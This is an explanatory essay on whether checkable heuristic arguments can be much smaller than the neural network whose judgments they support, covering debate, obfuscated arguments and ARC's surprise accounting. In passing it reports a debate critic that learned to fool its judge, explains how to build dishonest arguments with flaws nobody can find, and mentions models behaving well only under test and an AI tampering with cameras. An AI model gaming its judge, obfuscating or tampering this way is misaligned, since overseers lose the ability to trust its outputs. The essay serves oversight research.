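# Can a checkable argument for an AI's learned judgment be much smaller than the model?

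## What is a learned judgment, and why is it hard to check?

A neural network is, in practice, a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are mostly good, but nobody writes down why a given output is good. For example, a network trained this way might estimate that White has a 70% chance of winning from a given chess position. The estimate may well be better than a grandmaster's, but it has no chain of reasons behind it that the grandmaster could read. A learned judgment is an answer like this, which a model gives from patterns absorbed in training. A heuristic argument is a formal but revisable argument that a program can use. Can a heuristic argument much smaller than the model support a learned judgment, or is every adequate argument about as large and opaque as the weights?

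The question matters little in chess, because one can play the games out and count the wins. It matters more when nobody can look up the answer, or when people would learn it too late. Suppose a model recommends a plan because of consequences that it predicts but its users do not. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), want a training method that gets the model to report those consequences. But human reviewers can only reward answers that sound plausible to them, and those may not be the answers the model has the best grounds for.

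### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step about implications, as in logic or a computation. The other is to learn from data and generalise, as when someone recognises a pattern they have met many times before. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2021), Barnes gave an example of the second. Two people disagree about how to approach a physics problem, and one is sure that using conservation of energy will work better than adding up forces. That person has no logical argument for this, but has tried many problems and found that energy usually worked.

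Human experts are often in this position. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that earns 90% confidence and whose every step a layperson can verify. Part of the reason is that experts reason with concepts laypeople lack, and the reasoning gets longer when it is put in lay terms. Experts may also trust those concepts from experience, in which case there are no simpler principles to derive them from. Barnes and Christiano don't measure this gap, but everyday experience with experts, such as good mechanics, makes it hard to doubt.

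One might object that the distinction between learned judgment and explicit reasoning cannot be fundamental for a machine, because a network's judgment is a computation in which every multiplication is an explicit step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post on complexity theory, partly supports this objection. If any computation can run on a simple standard machine with only a polynomial slowdown (the extended Church-Turing thesis), then whatever a model computes also has a version made of steps that a person could judge. But that version may be far too long to check, since even a quadratic slowdown turns a million steps into a trillion. The post warns that the human-checkable version could be as long as the entire training dataset, even though the model has learned a heuristic that reaches the answer quickly. On this view, learned judgment and explicit reasoning differ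 in the length of the written-out argument, and the practical question is whether that argument is short enough for anyone to check.

### Debate

Debate is an attempt to check arguments that are too long to read. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that, after enough training, being right will be the best way to win.

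The method relies on splitting big claims into smaller ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program and another AI reviews it. The reviewer alleges that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step, and the reviewer alleges that a library called in one of those steps behaves differently than the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs another version. The human judge then has to verify only one narrow claim, by looking up a version number.

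The full argument is like a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and "leaves" at the bottom that are simple enough to check directly. If every claim splits in two, twenty levels give about a million leaves, but a debate follows a single path down, so the judge sees only about twenty steps. The judge's confidence in the rest of the tree comes from the opponent's search. In Barnes's description, one debater has the tree in mind and the other searches it for a bad leaf, so if an able and motivated searcher ends up at a leaf that is fine, the whole tree is probably fine. Irving and colleagues argued that, with optimal play, a judge with modest computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This result depends heavily on optimal play, which means that the searcher always finds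 a bad leaf if there is one.

Debate has since been tested in real training runs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, August 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, with a language model as judge. Training against the judge alone led to lower peak accuracy than training against the true answers, and adding a critic recovered about 45% of the difference. But the critic also learned to fool the judge by using capital letters and alleging catastrophic flaws, and the team had to cap the length of its critiques to stop accuracy from collapsing. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reports that debate outperformed a single AI adviser when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

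Competition mathematics is easier to check, though, because a good answer comes with a written derivation. Barnes expected debate to be extremely inefficient at best for learned judgments. For example, the person who prefers energy to forces could claim that the preference worked on the first half of the problems they have seen and that it worked on the second half, then invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater has kept records of those problems, so the opponent doesn't know which half to challenge.

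### A flaw that nobody can find

The same difficulty arises in arguments unrelated to training data. An obfuscated argument is a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. As of November 30, 2026, no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a way to factor keys of this size, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

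Two debaters, Honest and Dishonest, argue over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Honest says yes, points to a standard test that reports the number as composite, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Dishonest says no, and splits the claim into two halves, that there is no prime factor below some well-chosen X and that there is none above it. Both debaters know that at least one half is false, because the number is composite. But a debater who could reliably pick a false half at every split would eventually find a factor and so break RSA-2048, which Honest cannot do.

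The arithmetic needs a small correction. When a number N is the product of two different primes, one is below √N and the other above it, so Honest can name a false half at the first split (the upper half if the split point X is below √N, the lower half if X is above). The difficulty starts at the second split. The argument is simpler if Dishonest claims only that N has no prime factor up to √N, which is enough to make N prime, and we then split that range in two. Exactly one of N's two prime factors lies in the range, so exactly one half of the claim is false, but Honest can only guess which. The range runs up to about 2^1024, so finding the factor would take roughly a thousand correct choices in a row. If Honest guesses, the chance that the factor is still in the chosen range after k even splits is about 1 in 2^k.

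Honest says that Dishonest's argument contains a mistake but can't say where, and Dishonest can say the same about Honest's proof. Any step the judge checks in the honest proof will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest argument. To tell them apart, the judge must check a large share of the steps. A judge who can do that hardly needs a debate, since the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a program could read them through.

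Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this particular example would defeat debate. Finding a mistake in a primality proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so a critic's failure to find one counts for something against the critic, and Honest might be able to explain this to the judge. Their concern is with dishonest arguments that carry no such mark, and these turn out to be easy to make. Say the debater must defend a false statement F:

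- Pick a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claim both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false; if A is false, the first one is.
- To defend A, pick another coin-flip statement B, and claim "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". Treat "A implies F" the same way with a fresh statement C.

Exactly one of the four claims at the bottom is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of doubling, there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a judge who spot-checks ten has about a 1% chance of finding it. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either, so questioning the debater will not reveal it.

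Honest arguments, like dishonest ones of this kind, often don't match how the debater actually reached a view on the question, so a judge can't reliably identify the dishonest ones by noticing that they look contrived. An honest debater who reached the answer by intuition has to either justify the intuition to the judge or build a long argument that avoids it, and the long argument may also fail if any one of its many steps fails. Honest arguments therefore look like dishonest ones partly because honest debaters rely on learned judgments.

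### Debates between people

Irving and others had raised the theoretical worry years earlier that debating well might take more computation than any debater has. A series of experiments with people made this worry pressing. *Writeup* describes experiments from the second half of 2019 in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people who knew physics play the AI debaters, before judges who knew much less. In a typical question, taken from the book *Thinking Physics*, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge must decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

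Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used a phrase like "the iceberg" to include the air bubble in one place and exclude it in another. To remedy this, the team made each round focus on one disputed claim and let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been said since.

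A debate about two pipes squirting water was harder to fix. Barnes played both sides. Without friction, both pipes had to squirt equally far, or one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the wrong step. The impossibility of perpetual motion was a reason to reject the conclusion, but it did not bear on any particular step of the Bernoulli argument.

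By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano could, as far as they could tell, construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying, with no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim. They also wrote honest arguments for comparison, two of which had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of the tree, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Even if each of 30 independent claims is 99% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 74%.

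The evidence is weaker than the problem's reputation might suggest. It consists of worked examples, which the team did not systematically show to other experts to see whether they would find the flaw. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated the effect by experiment. The examples are good evidence that people can build such arguments, but weaker evidence that AI debaters would learn to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, arguing that obfuscation arose in these debates without anyone trying to produce it.

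Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can show that an argument is sound only if the argument is small enough that random checks would probably find a flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds despite a few flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. Those decisions require either a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or grounds for trusting what the model has learned from its data without arguing each case separately.

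### Three sizes

In a debate, the debaters build a new argument for every question. Barnes told Filan about an alternative, which is to go over the training data once and produce a single object that captures what there is to learn from it. People with AI assistance would then consult that object for every later question. When the goal is to trust what the model has learned, the argument that has to be small could therefore be either the one built for a single question or the object used for all of them.

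The size of **the whole model** is the number of bits in its weights. Ten billion weights at 16 bits each come to 160 billion bits, or 20 gigabytes. **An explanation of the whole model** is a string describing the model's structure that a program uses to estimate the model's behavior. It covers all inputs, and people don't need to be able to read it. **An argument for one judgment** covers one answer to one input.

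These sizes can differ greatly. If White has mate in one, the argument that White is winning is one move long, however large the network. In a quiet position, the same network may combine thousands of weak regularities into its 70%, and an argument for that one number might need much of the explanation of the whole network. A long explanation can also be worth its length if it shortens the answers to many questions. The solution to the ice-cube puzzle takes half a page if the reader has a physics textbook, but otherwise it must include the relevant chapters. A claim that a judgment has a short argument therefore means little unless we know whether the length includes the explanation the argument relies on.

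## What is a heuristic argument, and how is its size counted?

Mathematicians can often estimate an answer they cannot prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the example of estimating how many twin primes there are below some large number N. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Christiano, Neyman and Xu all worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that wants to apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks.

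A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is harder to find. If we know of no connection between the two events, we can multiply their probabilities, which gives about 1/(ln N)² for each pair and about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes below N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, so we should expect infinitely many twin primes.

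The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence. Given estimates of P(A) and P(B), and no information about how A and B are related, we take P(A and B) to be P(A) × P(B). This is only a default, and we revise the estimate if we find a connection. For example, the same multiplication predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is false because one of x and x + 1 is always even. For twin primes, accounting for even numbers raises the estimate, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. With this and all the other known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%.

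A heuristic argument is a formal argument of this kind. It gives a best estimate, assuming no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and can be revised when someone points out more. An argument that can be revised in this way is usually called "defeasible".

A heuristic estimate can be wrong by chance. The corrected estimate for the number of twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about 1.6, but there are actually four (starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091). A count that averages 1.6 comes out at four or more about 7% of the time, so this error is not a concern. It is more serious when an estimate leaves out relevant structure. The same style of reasoning gives probability 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three expected up to a million, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a more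 careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and accounting for this lowers the probability from 1 to 0.

On the other hand, Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, though rare, and Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia lists, but they warn that they may be too easily convinced without formal rules for such arguments. The probability in a heuristic argument accounts only for chance, so how far to trust it also depends on how hard people have looked for structure that would change it.

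### What a proof has to rule out

A proof about a neural network must cover every way its parts might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior being explained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image-recognition network in which one neuron detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. The weights between them suggest that the later neuron will respond when the earlier one does. A proof would have to show that no third neuron cancels the signal, whereas a heuristic argument assumes that none does until someone finds one. When a proof cannot rule out an interaction, it must allow for the worst case, which weakens its guarantee. In other researchers' proofs about one very small network, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

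Christiano and colleagues give a more extreme example. Fifteen balls start in the left half of a frictionless pool table, all moving in random directions, and we want to know the chance that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds. To calculate this exactly, we have to track 60 numbers at once, four for each ball. If we treat the balls as independent, we only need to track the four numbers for a typical ball, and we get an answer very close to 50%. The same calculation works for 10²⁰ gas molecules. But a proof would have to rule out every pattern that the collisions could produce, and in a large enough physical system those patterns might include living things.

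### The estimator and the explanation

ARC's proposal has two parts, an explanation and an estimator. The explanation, called π, covers the whole model and is written in a formal language. The estimator, called G, is an algorithm that takes the model and π and estimates some property of the model's behavior, such as how often it produces a certain output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so a program checks them instead of a person.

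G always returns a number, even with no explanation, whereas a proof checker can reject a bad proof and leave the question open. ARC illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the twenty square roots from √101 to √120. With no explanation, G should count each digit as 4.5 and return 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, so once π includes that calculation, G should return 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, and adding that calculation brings the estimate back to 90.

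For a larger computation, π might list the pairs of intermediate quantities that are correlated. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that works through a computation step by step, tracks the correlation of each pair on the list and sets all other correlations to zero. A computation with 10,000 steps has about 50 million pairs, so tracking only the few thousand that matter saves a lot of work.

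Zero is not always a sensible default. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and the list gives a correlation of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but leaves out X and Z. With zero for the missing correlation, the estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but a square can't have a negative average. Setting the missing correlation to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives a sensible 0.42, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient rule that repairs such cases in general. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has since made progress on one family, wide networks with random weights, where its estimator beats random sampling. But these networks haven't learned anything, so they have no learned judgments to explain.

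Whoever writes π can bias the estimate by choosing what to include. Someone who shows G only those square roots whose sixth digit is above 4.5 will push the estimate up, even though every calculation is correct. Christiano and colleagues show that letting an opponent reply, as in debate, can fail to fix this. They construct an infinite sum with a finite value, in which a third of the terms are positive and the rest are negative but half as large. If two debaters take turns revealing one term each, the one arguing for a high value gains more per turn, and the estimate grows forever. They think only badly behaved quantities have this problem, but they haven't proved it.

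### A short explanation that saves a lot of work

Suppose we want to know how often a model produces a catastrophic output, and we have a second program that flags such outputs. In an example from ARC, the explanation points out that this program flags an output only when three conditions all hold, that each condition holds once in a million outputs, and that the three are independent. About a million samples are enough to estimate each rate, so three million samples give an estimate of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Without the explanation, we would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see the event even once. At a million samples a second, that is three seconds against more than 30,000 years. (These are bare minimums. A million samples contain no instance of a one-in-a-million event 37% of the time, so a careful person would take perhaps a hundred times more in both cases.)

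The explanation can be very short because it assumes by default that the three conditions are independent. That assumption is also where it is most likely to go wrong. If one unusual kind of input triggers all three conditions together, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

In this example, G still uses samples to find the three rates. ARC would like to replace the samples with "mechanistic" estimates, which roughly means that G deduces the rates from the model's structure. Say a model takes n-bit inputs, and we estimate from a crude argument that its average output is 0. We then try 100 inputs, and the model returns 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but without any further explanation, a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it includes the 100 observed outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs. If n is 20,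 that is about 0.0001.

Sampling doesn't explain why the model returns 1, since it would give the same answer if someone had scrambled the model's code beyond recognition. Christiano and colleagues concede that a thousand successes in a thousand random trials are more convincing than a heuristic argument, because with random trials there is no key consideration that one might have overlooked. But if the model always returns 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of this fact, and G can't return 1 until it has that explanation. ARC also conjectures that, given a good enough explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute (the matching sampling principle).

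ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its latest working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, whether in the whole model or in any part of it. A mechanistic estimator can still make random choices. For example, suppose we score each number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and want the average score. The estimator can add up the scores of m randomly chosen numbers, but it must then divide the total by 2³⁰ rather than by m, as sampling would.

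### Surprise accounting

Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a good explanation should make the behavior less surprising without being too surprising itself. ARC later turned this into a method called surprise accounting. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprise of ten bits. An explanation's total surprise is its own surprise plus the surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

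ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates that combines the inputs into one value, and the bottom half is another tree of seven gates that combines the same inputs. A final gate joins the two halves, and some wires have NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

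With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise.

Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, since it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits.

The next step is to compare the NOT gates in the two halves. At the eight inputs, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other has a plain wire. At the seven later positions, the halves match. Stating these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits, which brings the count so far to 16. The coincidences also mean that corresponding values in the two halves tend to be opposites. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half at each of the three layers of gates, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. It shrinks this way because,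 roughly, the correlation is preserved when the paired gates are of different types and becomes zero when they are of the same type, and we have not yet noticed any pattern in the types. Two fair true-or-false values with a correlation of −0.125 are both FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875, so the OR gate gives TRUE with probability 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.

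Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs, for a total of 23. We now know that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, and "something or its negation" is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
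|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| List of all 256 outputs | 256 | 0 | 256 |

The third row is almost useless by itself, because it uses 15 bits to save 15.08. A search that only kept clear improvements would stop at the OR gate and never find the 23-bit explanation. This suggests that finding explanations one small step at a time may be difficult.

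The last row shows why checking every case explains little. The list accounts for every output, but it doesn't explain why all 256 entries are TRUE. The sentence "the circuit always outputs TRUE" has the same defect. It is short, but it is as surprising as the fact we wanted to explain, so it also counts as 256 bits.

The right explanation can have the smallest total before we try all 256 inputs. After 54 tests that all come out TRUE, the total is 54 bits with no explanation, about 23.4 with the OR gate alone, and 23 with the full pattern. The full pattern now has the smallest total of the three, and it also gives the output for the 202 untested inputs.

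To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior. ARC built this circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying its negation into the bottom half and adding an OR gate, so there should be no further pattern to find. A plain lookup table is good enough when no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Suppose a network has memorized a thousand random ten-digit phone numbers. Each carries about 33 bits, and no pattern connects them, so the best explanation is a list of about 33,000 bits. If a network has instead learned a method for multiplying numbers, a description of the method should take far fewer bits than a table of products.

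These bit counts depend on how we define a random circuit. If nine out of ten gates in a random circuit were ORs, noticing that the final gate is an OR would add only 0.15 bits. For real networks, nobody has settled what the equivalent of a random circuit is, and ARC still describes surprise accounting as informal.

### Length, surprise and time

The 23-bit explanation is about half the size of the model, a circuit that takes 45 bits to write down at one bit for each gate and one for each place where a NOT gate could go. With 32 inputs, a circuit built in the same way takes 189 bits and its explanation takes 95, while a list of its outputs would take more than four billion. The explanation is therefore far smaller than a list of outputs, but it remains about half the size of the circuit however large the circuit gets.

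The explanation is much shorter in words. "The bottom half is the negation of the top half" is equally long for eight inputs and for eight million. Its surprise grows with the number of inputs, because more gates have to be arranged that way by chance for the sentence to be true. Length matters to anyone who has to store or read an explanation, but surprise is a better test of whether it explains anything.

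The time needed to use an explanation is separate from its size. If G accepts the 23-bit explanation without checking it, it can return the answer immediately. A program that verifies the explanation must make 23 comparisons, which is still far quicker than running the circuit 256 times. Other explanations can take an enormous amount of time to use. AlphaZero is a neural network that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. ARC points out that, in principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed explains everything about the network, including why it might give White a 70% chance in some position. But to use this explanation, G would have to repeat all of AlphaZero's training. ARC guesses that a useful explanation might add a series of longer programs that each take less time to run, though it admits that its ideas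 here are half-baked.

Verifying an explanation can also take far more computation than using it. For example, a training process might try a huge number of random networks and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. A program with access to that process could record this in π, but G would have no quick way to confirm it. ARC allows G to use π without verifying it, and suggests that an estimator that had to verify its explanation might take longer by a factor equal to the model's size in bits. For a model with ten billion 16-bit weights, that factor is about 160 billion.

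An explanation can be small in every respect and still be worthless. If we only ask G for one number, π can contain that number, which takes a few dozen bits and no time to use, and leaves no error. To prevent this, ARC requires the same π to work for questions drawn at random from a large family. A short string generally can't contain the answers to every question in the family unless it describes something about how the model produces those answers.

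## Must the argument show that the model gives this answer, or that the answer is right?

A chess network gives White a 70% chance of winning. Someone who asks for an argument supporting that number might want it to show that the network outputs 70%, or that 70% is right.

To check that the model gives a particular answer, a program can load the weights, feed in the position and read off the number. For a network with ten billion weights, this takes roughly 20 billion multiplications and additions, and it would take just as many if the network's answers were nonsense. If this were all we wanted to show, the argument could always be far smaller than the model, because an instruction to run the model would be enough.

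Whether 70% is right depends on chess, so running the network again won't settle it. An argument that it is right has to connect what happens inside the network to what happens on the board. Arguments of this kind are the only ones whose minimum size is hard to determine.

Such an argument is different from an explanation of why the network outputs 70%, though the two are easy to confuse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "explanatory faithfulness" for how well an explanation fits a model. An explanation can fit a model perfectly even when the model is wrong. Suppose the network gives a queen its full value even when the queen is trapped in a corner and can't move. A faithful explanation of the 70% would include this mistake, and anyone who understood the explanation should trust the 70% less.

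Sometimes we also need to know why the model gave a correct output. In an example from ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), a model predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. It might predict this because a person will be standing there, or because someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. The prediction is correct in both cases, so comparing it with the footage doesn't tell us whether anyone is in the room. To find that out, we need an explanation of the prediction that is specific enough to distinguish the two cases.

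### What is a queen worth?

Chess players count a queen as worth about nine pawns, a value they learned from experience rather than from the rules. ARC used to imagine that an explanation of a chess network could take this value as given. An ARC researcher called this idea scary in 2026, because an explanation could then take "the model tells the truth" as given too.

ARC has since changed its mind, and the researcher now thinks we should explain everything in a purely computational system. A game between two chess programs is such a system, since we have the rules and both programs in full. For example, an estimator should be able to deduce that a model is 96.2% (an illustrative figure) less likely to beat a particular opponent if it loses its queen.

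The estimate also has to be more accurate than one from playing many games for the same computing time, and it can't assume that unplayed games resemble played ones. Say the model wins half its games with the queen, and therefore 1.9% without it. If we play 10,000 games of each kind, we will typically measure the drop to within about 0.3 percentage points. The estimator also needs explanations of both players, because the value of a queen depends on what each can do with it.

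Christiano gives a similar example in *Returning to ARC* (August 2026). We can measure how often GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, solves random math problems, but we can't work out that rate by analyzing how the model operates. Mathematics settles which answers are right and we have every weight of the model, so the question is precise, and all we lack is an explanation for the rate.

Below the post, a commenter asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. ARC answered that it should help find positions where the program goes wrong. To do this, one would identify the assumptions the program's success depends on and then violate them. If a program deliberately played badly in certain situations, the estimated chance of winning should fall in those situations, though the estimator would never output that the program "isn't trying". A person couldn't learn the rules of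 chess from such an explanation. ARC expects chess programs to be about as hard to explain as language models, and has not yet fully explained even the simplest networks it studies.

If time doesn't matter, a short argument can always establish who is winning a chess game under perfect play, because the rules fit on a page and determine the result of every position. But working through them could mean examining something like 10⁴⁴ positions. A usable argument needs shortcuts, such as the value of a queen or the weakness of a certain pawn structure, and a good network may have learned thousands of these. The argument's size depends on how many shortcuts it needs and how much support each one requires.

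### Facts that have to come from data

Now suppose the opponent is a human grandmaster. How much the queen matters then depends partly on how people play when they are behind. This is an empirical regularity, which we have to observe because nobody can deduce it from the rules or the network.

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC until January 2025, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model, continuing "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would have to include the 2008 election, the economic conditions behind it, and so on back through history. None of this is inside the network, which learned only that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in its training text. An explanation has to take that pattern as given.

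This seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. ARC admits that there is no mechanistic way to find out how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. It answers that training has heavily optimized the model to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized nature this way. We can therefore learn about the world from samples, as long as we don't judge the model that way. The exception is data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the training data.

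Using samples only to learn about the world can make our estimate of a model's failure rate more accurate. Suppose a model's input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown center, and we know from the model's structure that it fails whenever the number is above 3. The true center is 0, so the model fails 0.135% of the time. If we count failures in 1,000 samples, we expect one or two, and the typical error in our estimate is about 0.12 percentage points, almost as large as the failure rate. If we instead use the samples to estimate the center and then calculate how much of the curve lies above 3, the typical error is about 0.014 points, about an eighth as large.

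The improvement relies on the input following a bell curve. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve predicts, the calculation will give a wrong answer with high confidence, whereas counting would eventually correct the error. An argument about the world therefore depends heavily on which facts we assume.

### Which facts may we assume?

Matolcsi thinks ARC's project is most likely to fail at deciding which facts have no explanation inside the model. It is harmless to accept without explanation that "Obama" follows "Barack". But we could also say that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, and that this is a regularity in the data that needs no further explanation. An argument that assumes this is very short, but it gives no protection against a model that behaves well only during tests.

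Other facts are in between. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation of the model would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. But then the search for explanations might have to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned, and could take far more computation than training the model did. (ARC calls the separate problem of how to divide limited computation among the things to explain "capacity allocation".) Leaving everything about the outside world out of the explanation wouldn't solve this, because a model's knowledge of the world is probably hard to separate from the rest of its computation.

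The problem gets worse when a model uses tools. If it solves problems by running code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the code interpreter works. While Matolcsi was at ARC, its answer was that the explanation should contain as much information about such things as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with the aim of explaining the model's actual accuracy, since the model's information about a tool can at most explain why it *expects* to be accurate. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that he couldn't tell outsiders what it means for an argument to have explained a behavior. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans.

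In the 2026 reply, the researcher favors showing that a tool's results are actually accurate. The explanation has to include facts such as "when I type a mathematical expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result", which a program learns from data. The researcher thinks we don't need a line between what we may and may not assume, because we can prefer simpler facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, while "The model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher hopes to find a large collection of simple facts about the data and derive the model's performance from them.

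This does deal with the example that worried Matolcsi most. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 words and word fragments, so naming two of them takes about 31 bits, while describing a large model can take billions. But the estimator already has the model, so the assumption "this model behaves nicely" takes only a few words to state. It is complicated only if our assumptions have to describe the data without mentioning the model. That seems to be what the reply means, since it describes learning facts about the training distribution and then explaining the model from them, but its answer to Matolcsi depends largely on this restriction.

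The example of apples and the Moon is harder, because a single law of gravity may well be simpler than a long list of things that fall. A preference for simple facts could therefore lead the search to the very theory that the model lacks. The reply proposes learning facts about the world much as the model did, by training on predictions, so that the search finds roughly what the model could have found. This is reasonable, but it makes what counts as an assumption depend on the training procedure. The researcher concedes that this still leaves the question of how to allocate capacity among the facts that could be learned.

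Simplicity is also a poor guide when other agents are involved. Most people expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. In a world full of agents, there is often no other short explanation. If an AI that guards a diamond hires people, or builds a second AI, to keep the cameras showing the diamond, a simple assumption about the outside world is that these agents are competent and want the cameras to show a diamond. That assumption holds whether they protect the diamond or tamper with the cameras. The researcher agrees that we would then be uncertain whether the second AI can be trusted, and adds that the first AI would be too. ARC doesn't promise to remove this uncertainty.

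Even a good set of simple facts may not establish that an answer is right. Suppose a model learns to diagnose skin conditions from photographs that doctors have labeled. We could explain its high score by assuming that patients with certain marks have a certain disease, or by assuming that doctors who see those marks *diagnose* that disease. The two assumptions are about equally simple and predict the same labels. Under the second, the argument shows only that the model answers as a doctor would. To show that the diagnosis is correct, we also need evidence that the doctors were right, such as biopsies, which we can't get by analyzing the weights.

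A commenter on *Returning to ARC* made a broader version of this point: we cannot tell from a model's computation whether its behavior was truthful or manipulative, because that also depends on people and circumstances outside the model. Another commenter asked what would ensure that ARC's methods preserve the intended meaning of a property such as alignment. ARC replied that it is starting with questions about computations, which have an exact meaning, and will then move on to things we can observe. ARC's ideas about the hardest questions, such as whether a diamond is really there or only appears to be on camera, are far from complete.

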